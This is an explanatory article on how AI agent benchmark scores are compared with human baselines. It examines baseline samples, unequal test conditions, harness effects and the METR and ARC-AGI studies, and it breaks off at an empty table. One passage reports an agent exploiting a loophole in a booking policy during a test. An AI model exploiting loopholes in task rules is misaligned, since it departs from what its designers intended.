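# AI agent benchmark trends, human baselines and the limits of extrapolation

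## What it means to say that an agent matches humans

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and chooses again, so it can take many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers assess agents by comparing their performance with that of people on the same tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. On a chart, the scores of successive models form a curve, and the human score is a horizontal line. When the curve crosses the line, someone usually claims that agents now match humans.

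Comparing AI agents with people is useful for two reasons. Hardly anyone knows what a score of 66% on a test of computer use means, but everybody has some idea of what a person at a desk can do. And anyone who wants to know which jobs a machine could take over has to compare it with the people who do them now. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, accept human performance as a reference point but find that such comparisons often mislead, because the result depends on the benchmark and on the sample of people tested. They cite models that score 85 to 88% on doctoral-level science questions, where experts in the field average about 70%, and agents that reach only 50 to 70% of human performance. These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and different people.

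### How a test runs

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, which some sources call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the developer of the Claude models, testing "an agent" therefore means testing the harness and the model together. (The guide keeps a separate name, evaluation harness, for the software that hands out the tasks and collects the scores.)

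Suppose a benchmark consists of ten bookkeeping tasks. In one, the agent receives a bank statement, a ledger with several errors and a spreadsheet program, with instructions to correct the ledger. It opens both files, compares them line by line, edits some entries and stops. A grader, here a short script, then compares the edited ledger with a correct copy and records a pass or a fail. The grade does not depend on what the agent wrote about its own work. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

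Each such attempt is called a trial. The same model can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, so evaluators run several. The agent's success rate on a task is the share of trials it passes, and its score is the average success rate over all ten tasks.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, puts this into symbols. A task *M* is a family of instances *μ* (all the ledgers one might have to correct), and a distribution *p*<sub>M</sub> gives the frequency with which each instance occurs. A system *π* produces a result *R*(*π*, *μ*), say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and its performance on that instance is the expected value *ψ*(*π*, *μ*) = E[*R*(*π*, *μ*)]. A benchmark score estimates the average of *ψ* over the instances that the designers picked. If they picked mostly easy ledgers, the score may estimate that average accurately and still be a poor guide to performance on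 the ledgers in a real office. Burden notes that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but that both may be bad, since the test may have been trivial.

### From a score to a point on a chart

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the benchmark's tasks, and it gives a point of comparison for the agent's score. In the bookkeeping example, suppose the agent scores 70%. Ten office workers with no accounting training average 40% on the same tasks, and five accountants average 80%.

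Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, contains a chart of this kind, with a line marked "Human baseline" at 100%. For each benchmark and year, the editors express the best model's score as a percentage of the human score, so 105% means a result 5% better than the baseline. By the same method, the bookkeeping agent would score 175% against the office workers (70 divided by 40) and 87.5% against the accountants (70 divided by 80), even though the agent and its trials are the same in both cases. A reader who sees only the chart cannot tell which of these two comparisons a point represents.

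### Five things a claim of parity must fix

The claim that an agent matches humans is incomplete unless it specifies the system, the people, the tasks, the conditions and the standard of success. Two readers who make different assumptions about any of these can disagree without either being wrong.

The system is the model plus its harness, and the harness can change how models rank. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports results from ShellBench, a benchmark of personal chores such as handling emails and bills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and worse in another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that it is odd to credit intelligence to a model and harness together, and compares this to concluding that a person becomes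 more intelligent when given a calculator. It still recommends testing the two together, because outsiders often cannot separate them and because people will use them together.

Burnell and colleagues propose drawing the human baseline from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A firm that wants to know whether an agent can do its engineers' work would do better to test engineers. Either choice is defensible as long as anyone who claims that an agent matches humans says which humans it was compared with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' reports on their tests of AI models, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them.

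Naming the tasks matters even within a single occupation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The figure is 79% for checking on training runs, but agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). Saying that "agents can do about half of AI research" would fairly summarize the first figure but mislead readers about the other two.

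Conditions are everything besides the task that affects the result: time, money, tools, number of attempts and instructions. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and tools. Giving both the same tools can change what the human baseline measures. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task as a reference for the agent, and they could use an AI coding assistant. This is sensible because many professionals now work that way, but it means the baseline describes people with an AI assistant. An agent that fell short of it might still beat the same people working alone.

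The standard of success covers what counts as a pass and how often the agent must achieve it. If an agent passes a task in 75% of trials, the chance that it passes at least once in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Evaluators call this pass@k, where *k* is the number of trials. The chance that it passes all three times, called pass^k, is 0.75³, or about 42%. The 98% may matter to someone who can pick the one good answer out of three, but a company that lets the agent answer its customers should look at the 42%. The grader can also be wrong about what a good result is. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better solution than the one the test's designers had in mind.

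### Four claims that share one phrase

Even with all five points settled, "matches humans" can express claims of very different strength. The bookkeeping results are enough to pull them apart.

The most modest claim is that the agent is better than the average person tested. The agent scored 70% and the office workers averaged 40%, so this claim is true. It covers only the ten office workers tested and does not yet extend to others.

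The agent does not outperform experts, scoring 70% against their 80%. "Expert" is also a vague term. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a graded scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a system on that scale is "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. An agent that matched the average accountant would therefore be rated "competent", not "expert".

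An agent can beat experts on most tasks in a set and still trail them on average. Suppose the agent passes seven of the ten tasks in every trial and always fails the other three, because each is missing a receipt that a bookkeeper would have to request from the supplier. If four of the five accountants pass each task, the agent beats them on seven tasks but averages 70% to their 80%. Headlines often report wins on most tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), for example, reports that the model won on "86 of 100 scientific coding tasks". That claim is precise, but it only covers a hundred tasks in which the agents had up to 12 hours to modify programs that already worked.

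Averages can also overstate how well a model compares with people. When a Microsoft model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, against 89.8 for people, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that this did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task in the suite. A model can lead by half a point on average and still do clearly worse than people on several tasks.

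The strongest claim is that the agent can do any task a person can do. Unlike the others, this claim is about breadth, so Morris and colleagues separate breadth (generality) from depth (performance). *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. Today's general models can do a much wider range of tasks, but their performance is uneven. The *AI Index Report 2026* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

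Writers on AGI disagree about how much breadth the term requires, so they can agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond.

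No finite benchmark can prove the strongest claim, that an agent matches humans on any task, but one task that people do reliably and the agent does not is enough to refute it. Burden notes that tasks can be combined without limit (his example is solving an equation by way of a Latin poem), so nobody can test them all. Anyone who generalizes from ten tasks, or ten thousand, to all tasks is assuming that the sample represents the rest.

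### The argument from the chart to the conclusion

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a chart of the time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The paper's forecast was conditional. If the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* the complaint is that many readers dropped the condition, and the restriction to software with it, and came away believing that AI able to replace most remote workers was five years off. Their reasoning, which is also the usual reasoning from other charts with a human line, needs six premises:

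1. The baseline represents people. Those who sat the test perform about as well as the people whom the conclusion is about.
2. The conditions are equal, or the differences are too small to matter.
3. The scale measures difficulty, so that an agent higher up the chart has mastered harder tasks.
4. The tasks represent work, including the work that nobody has turned into a test.
5. The fitted trend is real: the curve reflects growing ability and would survive a different choice of models, tasks or formula.
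6. The trend continues past the last data point.

Therefore agents will match people at work in general, at about the date where the extended curve reaches the required height.

The sections that follow examine each premise in turn.

The number of premises needed depends on the claim. The claim that an agent did better than the people tested, on the tasks tested, needs little more than the premise about equal conditions. The claim that agents can already do any job also needs the premises about people and about work, and a forecast needs all six. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, and the six were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The premises are surely not independent, and most of them can be partly true, so the calculation only illustrates that a conclusion can be far less certain than each of the six premises it depends on.

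If a claim that an agent matches humans rests on a false premise, it doesn't follow that the agent is worse than people. Careless volunteers make an agent look better than it is, while a clumsy harness makes it look worse. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that the evidence did not support claims that language systems had overtaken people, but that without properly designed comparisons it did not support claims that people were still ahead either.

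## Human baselines and who the humans are

Using a chart to make a claim about people in general assumes that the baseline represents them. Wei and co-authors (2025) reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations and found widespread faults in how researchers produce them. Romero and colleagues name three: evaluators use small or convenience samples, test people and models on different items, and report no uncertainty. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to recruit, which in AI research often means graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers.

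### Four kinds of baseline

Suppose *n* people attempt *m* tasks, and let *x*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if person *j* passes task *i* and 0 otherwise. A human baseline condenses this grid of ones and zeros into a single number. That number depends on whom the evaluator recruited and on how the evaluator combined their results. Four kinds are common:

- An average-layperson baseline is the mean of all the *x*<sub>ij</sub> when the participants are ordinary members of the public.
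- A domain-expert baseline is the same mean when all the participants have relevant training.
- A best-performer baseline is the highest score of any one participant, max<sub>j</sub> (1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>ij</sub>.
- An any-of-several baseline is the share of tasks that at least *k* participants passed, where *k* is usually 1 or 2.

In the bookkeeping example, four of the five accountants pass each of the ten tasks. Their average is 80%, but the any-of-several baseline is 100% because at least two people pass each task. The best performer scores 80% if the failures are spread evenly, and 100% if the same accountant fails every task. An agent that scored 90% would beat the accountants' average but fall short of their any-of-several baseline.

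The any-of-several score also rises with the size of the panel. If 10% of people can solve a task, the chance that at least one person solves it is 41% with a panel of five and 88% with a panel of twenty. *H-ARC* (2024) used this kind of count for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. About ten online participants attempted each puzzle, and for 98.8% of the puzzles at least one of them found the answer. That is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't measure how well individual participants did.

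Benchmark designers have a good reason to count the tasks that at least two people can solve, because a task that nobody can solve may be broken. But the count depends on who is on the panel. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, six participants averaged 69% on 200 tasks, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two of them. One of the tasks that missed this bar required Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one participant knew, and it would have passed with two physicists on the panel.

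A best-performer baseline can describe a result that no single person achieved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts how many actions participants need in interactive environments whose rules they have to discover. One of its reference points combines the fewest actions anyone took on each level, even if different people set those records. The official score uses a more attainable baseline, the upper median of people's first runs.

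### ARC-AGI-2, where human level is 60% or 100%

Each task in ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports a human study of 407 people, which is large for the field. The participants had varied occupations and took the test in a conference room in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved. None of the background factors they reported, such as programming skill or experience with puzzles, was clearly related to their results.

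Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the average human score on this benchmark is 60% and that every evaluation task was solved by at least two people within two attempts. "Human level" can therefore mean 60%, the average layperson's score, or 100%, the share of tasks that at least two people solved.

The 100%, unlike the 60%, follows from how the tasks were selected. Chollet and colleagues started with more tasks than they needed and kept a task only if at least two participants had solved at least part of it within two attempts. According to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, nine or ten people attempted each task on average. If only one person in five can solve a task, the chance that at least two of nine people solve it is 1 − 0.8⁹ − 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or about 56%, so more than half of such tasks would survive the selection. A benchmark can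 therefore have a human score of 100% and still contain many tasks that most people fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar selection for the next version of the benchmark, whose designers removed or revised environments that proved too difficult.

The lower figure is also less reliable than it looks. Participants succeeded in 62% of their attempts at test grids, including attempts at tasks that the designers later dropped. For the tasks that were kept, Chollet and colleagues report 66% counted by test grid and 75% counted by task. They also counted every look at a task that lasted more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they had good reason to give up quickly on hard puzzles, which lowered the average. They would probably have scored higher if they had been required to finish every puzzle they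 opened.

In May 2025 the best model that Chollet and colleagues listed scored 3.0%. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) was the first to clearly pass the 60% line, scoring 72.9% when the next-best entries stood at 54.2% and 54.0%. It beat the average test-taker if the human average is taken as 60%, 62% or 66%, but not if it is taken as 75%, and it was 27 points short of the 100% line. (The 75% figure may include easier tasks that the designers set aside for training and that were not in the system's official test.) The benchmark's own numbers could therefore be used to support either the claim that AI had passed humans on ARC-AGI-2 or the claim that it was far behind.

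Chollet and colleagues report that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of computing power in late 2024, above what they call the nominal human baseline. But the first two people to test the benchmark's private tasks had scored 97% and 98%.

### The students behind the web and desktop baselines

ARC-AGI-2 is unusual in having hundreds of human test-takers. *WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service, and its human baseline comes from five computer science graduate students. They attempted one task from each of 170 templates, averaged 110 seconds per task and completed 78.24% of them.

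*VisualWebArena* (2024), a related benchmark that adds images, gives some idea why such people fail more than a fifth of everyday web tasks. Seven college students, some of whom had helped to write the tasks, completed 88.7% of a sample of 230. Their failures included lapses of attention and patience. One student put an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wishlist. Others gave up after searching for five or ten minutes, or picked the cheapest product without looking at all the pages. An agent that beats such a baseline may be more thorough than the students, which is useful, but it hasn't necessarily done anything they couldn't do.

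The students attempted only part of WebArena, but developers usually report an agent's score on all of it. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a web agent built at the electronics company NEC, puts the human sample at 179 tasks and compares agents on both that sample and the full benchmark.

| System | All 812 tasks | Tasks that people attempted |
|---|---|---|
| SteP | 33.5% | 40.8% |
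| CUGA | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| cotomi Act, basic version | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| cotomi Act, choosing among several candidate actions | 75.7% | 80.4% |
| Five graduate students | not tested | 78.2% |

Every agent scores 2 to 7 points higher on the tasks that people attempted than on the full benchmark. Comparing an agent's full-benchmark score with the students' score therefore makes the agent look worse than it is. Even the best version of cotomi Act trails the students by that comparison, but on the same tasks it leads them 80.4% to 78.2%. That lead amounts to about four tasks out of 179, and the basic version trails the students by about three. Oyamada and colleagues also had three annotators check every automatic grade their agent received, because the grader made mistakes, but they took the students' score from 2023. The fairest conclusion is that the best web agents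 of 2026 are about level with those five students on those tasks.

The questions in *GAIA* (2023) require web search and tool use. One asks for the city where the Vietnamese specimens described in a certain paper were deposited. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists human scores of 93.9%, 91.8% and 87.3% on GAIA's three levels of difficulty, an average of 91%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives 64.8% as the best result from 23 evaluations of agents on GAIA's 165 public questions. The scores in *MMAC-Copilot* are for the private test questions, so this comparison, like the usual one for WebArena, uses different question sets for people and agents. The sets would have to differ greatly to explain a gap of 26 points, and people were probably well ahead at the time. But the leaderboard figures date from October 2025, and agents can improve a lot in a year, so people may no longer be ahead.

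Some human baselines come from so few people that they may not describe a group at all. The human score in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) comes from one casual Windows user, who worked for about an hour and a half over five sittings. In *VideoWebArena* (2024), which tests the use of information from videos, the human score comes from three of the paper's own authors. They had built the test and knew what its tasks looked like, yet they scored only 73.9% on the part that requires remembering facts from a video.

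### Beginners, record holders and majority votes

Researchers who trained programs to play Atari video games learned earlier how much scores depend on which person sets the human baseline. They usually reported a normalised score, 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random), in which random play scores 0% and the human player scores 100%. Rainbow, a leading algorithm of the time, had a median score of about 200% across the games, and results like this supported claims of superhuman play.

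The human player whose scores served as the Atari baseline was close to a beginner. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced that player's scores with the world records, which existed for 58 of 61 games. On the old scale, where the player's score was 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%. With the records as the new 100%, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2% with no change to the algorithm, and it beat the record on two games.

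The 30-minute limit on Rainbow's games explains very little of the gap between its scores and those of the record holders, who had played for several hours. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit for a version of Rainbow that they had retrained under stricter rules, its median rose only from 2.61% to 2.83%. Comparing Rainbow with novices and comparing it with record holders are both legitimate. It played most games better than a novice but was nowhere near the best human players.

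In language understanding, the problem was more how researchers combined people's answers than how skilled those people were. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* examined SuperGLUE, a suite of ten tasks, six of which had a human baseline that the best systems had beaten. For most tasks, the human answer was a majority vote among several annotators, but for one, Word in Context, the baseline was the average of individual scores. The difference can be large. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. SuperGLUE's overall human score therefore averaged group results with individual results.

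The paper found other faults that made the people look worse. On six of the tasks, researchers estimated human performance from only 100 test items each, which for one task was 3% of the items the systems had to answer. Annotators earned $3.60 an hour on a reading task and up to $23.75 on others, and people with little reason to concentrate make more errors. Some official answers were also wrong or ambiguous. Systems can learn the quirks that lead to a wrong official answer, whereas a person who reads the text correctly is marked wrong.

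### Five, twenty or a hundred baseliners

Baseliners are the people who attempt benchmark tasks so that evaluators can compute a human baseline. A different group of baseliners would have produced a different baseline. If individual scores have a standard deviation *s*, the 95% margin of error on the average of *n* people is *t* × *s* / √*n*, where *t* is 2.78 for five people, 2.09 for twenty and 1.98 for a hundred. The table assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, a true average of 60% and scores that follow a bell curve. The middle column is for a single task that 60% of the baseliners solved, and gives the likely range for the share of the whole population that can solve it.

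| Baseliners | Margin on the average score | Range for one task | Expected score of the best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±19 points | 23% to 88% | 77% |
| 20 | ±7 points | 39% to 78% | 88% |
| 100 | ±3 points | 50% to 69% | 98% |

With five baseliners, an average of 80% is compatible with a population average anywhere from 61% to 99%. The bookkeeping agent's 70% would fall inside that range, so nobody could say with confidence whether it was worse than accountants in general. Quadrupling the number of people roughly halves the margin. In the last column, the best-performer baseline rises from 77% to 98% only because the evaluator recruited more people, so it means little unless the evaluator also reports how many were recruited.

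The tasks are also a sample. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate real desktop software, has 369 tasks. If a test-taker passes three quarters of them, the choice of these tasks over similar ones adds a margin of error of about ±4 points to the score. Testing more people does not reduce this margin. For the 179 tasks in the WebArena comparison, the equivalent margin is about ±6 points, which is larger than cotomi Act's two-point lead.

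None of these margins of error accounts for bias in who was tested, which is the bigger problem in most of the baselines above. Testing a hundred computer science graduate students would give a precise estimate of how well such students do, but it wouldn't show how well retired teachers do.

### A representative sample or a calibrated scale

Two proposals from 2026 try to fix the reference population. One, by Burnell and colleagues, would report what percentage of a representative sample of adults a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, instead of setting a single human baseline. A system below the sample's median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work.

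Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. A random sample of a hundred people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population, and a sample of twenty has an 82% chance. A claim that a machine matches nearly everybody therefore requires many hundreds of baseliners. They warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

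Romero and colleagues propose a scale based on the whole world's population. If a proportion *p* of people would succeed at a test item, its level is *L* = −log<sub>B</sub> *p*. With a base *B* of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. They estimate the base separately for each ability, so that a given level is equally rare whether the item tests reasoning or knowledge. Level 2 in reasoning would then mean the same thing for a system on any benchmark.

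No researcher has given these items to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate how the whole world would do, based on existing results such as those from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give the model a description of the group that took the test and tell it to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and language. To check the method, they had the model predict a full test sample's results from a subgroup's, and they report low errors for the best versions. This is encouraging, but extrapolating from some pupils to all the pupils in a study is a much smaller step than extrapolating from pupils to eight billion people.

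Burnell and colleagues propose observing people directly, while Romero and colleagues propose a less expensive method in which a model estimates human performance. Direct observation deserves more trust when a decision depends on the result. Model estimates could cover hundreds of benchmarks that will never have their own human data, but the current version handles only text questions with a right answer, which excludes many agent tasks. Neither method replaces testing a sample of the group a claim is about, such as accountants.

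### The cost of doing it properly

Evaluators usually excuse weak human baselines by saying that people are expensive. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) address this objection in *Position*, which argues for testing teams of people and AI systems together. They acknowledge that recruiting and coordinating participants is far slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions. To reduce the expense, they propose shared platforms that spread the cost over many research groups, and cheap automatic tests for routine work. They would use real participants only where a system is close to deployment or a field has no baseline yet. They also consider using AI models that imitate participants, but only for early screening, since such models probably underrepresent fatigue and the diversity of real people.

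Evaluators can collect a human baseline once and reuse it for every later model, which is an advantage over team studies. Students did WebArena tasks in 2023, and developers were still comparing agents with their results in 2026.

For short tasks, the excuse is weak even without such savings. Figures from Chollet and colleagues imply that the 407 participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study earned at most about $120,000 in total. The high-compute run of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 cost an estimated $20,000 per task, so that total would have covered at most about six tasks. Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*, puts the cost of the human panel at $17 per task, less than half the $38.99 for the system that scored 72.9%.

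Human baselines are expensive for long professional tasks, such as those METR's baseliners attempted, which lasted up to several hours. Suppose a benchmark has seven tasks that each take a specialist four hours, and specialists charge $100 an hour. Having 20 specialists attempt every task would cost $56,000, and 100 specialists would cost $280,000. At those prices, a small panel is defensible if the evaluator states its size and margin of error. Some of the worst faults cost almost nothing to fix. For example, an evaluator can make sure the agent is scored on the same tasks as the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why.

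### Baseliners with an AI assistant

Each of the seven tasks in *AppSci-Bench* has a soft limit of four hours. The test-taker must build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices, after questioning a simulated customer about what it should do. Human participants could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The AI agent they were compared with also ran on Opus 4.8.

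| Task | Two human attempts | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The agent beats the average of the two people on three of the seven tasks, but it beats the better of the two on only one, the slides. With only two people per task, neither count is strong evidence, and the two human scores on customer calls are 29 points apart.

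Because people had an assistant running the same model as the agent, the difference between the scores mainly reflects what a person adds to Opus 4.8, along with any advantage Claude Code has over the agent's own harness. One way people helped was by asking better questions, which drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for the agent on Opus 4.8. This comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether to leave such work to the agent alone, because the employees already have assistants.

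Finding out whether the agent outperforms an unaided person would require a second group of people working without the assistant. The baseline will also go out of date faster than one from unaided people, because a better assistant would raise the human scores along with the agent's.

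## Equal conditions for agent and human

The usual argument from a chart also depends on the agent and the people having worked under equal conditions. An evaluator can reverse the result by changing the time limit, budget, tools, number of attempts, harness or scoring rule, even with the same people and tasks.

The best-known case is RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. Test-takers can keep raising their score until time runs out. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had a total of 32 hours over several attempts, of which the best counted.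 Someone who saw only the two-hour figures would have concluded that AI had overtaken research engineers in 2024.

### Why the curves cross

An agent's score rises steeply with the time or money spent and then flattens, while a human's score rises slowly at first and keeps climbing. Humans start slowly because they may need hours to understand what a program does, whereas an agent can read it and try a first change within minutes. One engineer whom METR later interviewed about similar work would have had nothing to show after two hours. He spent about 20 hours on ideas that mostly failed, and then three to five hours tuning the one that worked.

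The flattening is more puzzling. If an agent does better than a person for $1,000, it isn't obvious why a company couldn't run it twice and get twice the gain. METR (2026) offers a model based on apple-picking. The agent quickly picks all the apples it can reach, leaving none within reach for a second run. People pick more slowly but reach higher, so they overtake the agent once the low apples run out. The model also predicts that an agent will do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, but that earlier work by people won't affect how it compares with them.

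Part of the agents' early lead may come from how the test was set up. The experts knew they had eight hours, and someone with a two-hour deadline would probably look for a quick improvement first. For this reason, METR (2026), in a review of ways to compare agents with people, recommends telling both sides their budget and scoring rule in advance, but says the size of the effect is unclear.

### Equal money on the NanoGPT speedrun

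The point where the curves cross can serve as a measure. METR calls it the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets the agent achieves more than people do for the same money, and at larger budgets it achieves less.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

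METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two prolific contestants reported spending 142 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record and scaled its estimates up, because they were too low for the six records with known hours. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

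METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including the rent for 32 graphics chips. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-timed each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but the repeated timings confirmed none of it.

The last step was to find where each agent's curve met the human line. If people gain *x*/2,500 percent for *x* dollars and the agent gains *a*(*x*) percent, the expenditure horizon is the largest *x* for which *a*(*x*) is at least *x*/2,500. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, and the other four models ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. For $3,300, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.3% faster, as much as people would have for the same money. By the end of its run it had gained about 1.5%, whereas people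 would have gained 4% for $10,000.

These results also show how agents have changed since RE-Bench. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining into the thousands of dollars, by roughly the same amount each time the spending doubled. Their gains therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so a human gain that grows in proportion to the budget must still overtake them eventually. METR published these results in July 2026, and later models may have moved the crossing point.

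The $2,500 figure is the weakest part of the calculation. METR calls it highly uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out research that contestants borrowed from published papers and most of the time they spent thinking. One contestant estimated that he spent about 500 hours on this background thinking over a year. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contestants reported. The language model's estimates are a poor check because they matched the contestants' reports only weakly. For one record, the model estimated about seven hours, while the contestant remembered 40.

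METR therefore recalculated the horizons of the two best models at other human prices:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human price changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. The expenditure horizon is a clear idea, but the $3,300 figure could easily be several times too high or too low. The speed-up is better established because METR timed it directly.

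Even with equal dollar budgets, the contestants and the agents worked differently. The contestants mostly used a single chip and spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records, which METR left out of the human cost. The agents had 32 chips running throughout, and their experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more economical harness would have cost much less without dramatically changing the horizons.

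The agents' memory of their training data also mattered. In trial runs that started from a 2024 record, they reproduced improvements that people had made later. METR discarded those runs and started the main ones from a record recent enough that no model, when asked, knew of later improvements.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness.

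*ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark of interactive games with unexplained rules, scores an agent by how many actions it takes compared with people. *VISTA* (2026) gives the score for a completed level as (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the upper-median number among first-time players who finished the level. A level score cannot exceed 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.

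Because of the squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets only 25% of the credit, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). In a game with six levels whose weights add up to 21, an agent that completes every level with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. An agent that matches the human pace on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. The second agent therefore ranks higher, although it would rank lower by number of games completed.

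*ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game. A model can therefore reason for any length of time and call tools between moves without lowering its score, though doing so still costs money.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every developer's model. It lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the record grows too long, replaces it with a summary (compaction). Both harnesses give the model all the game information it needs to win.

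| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
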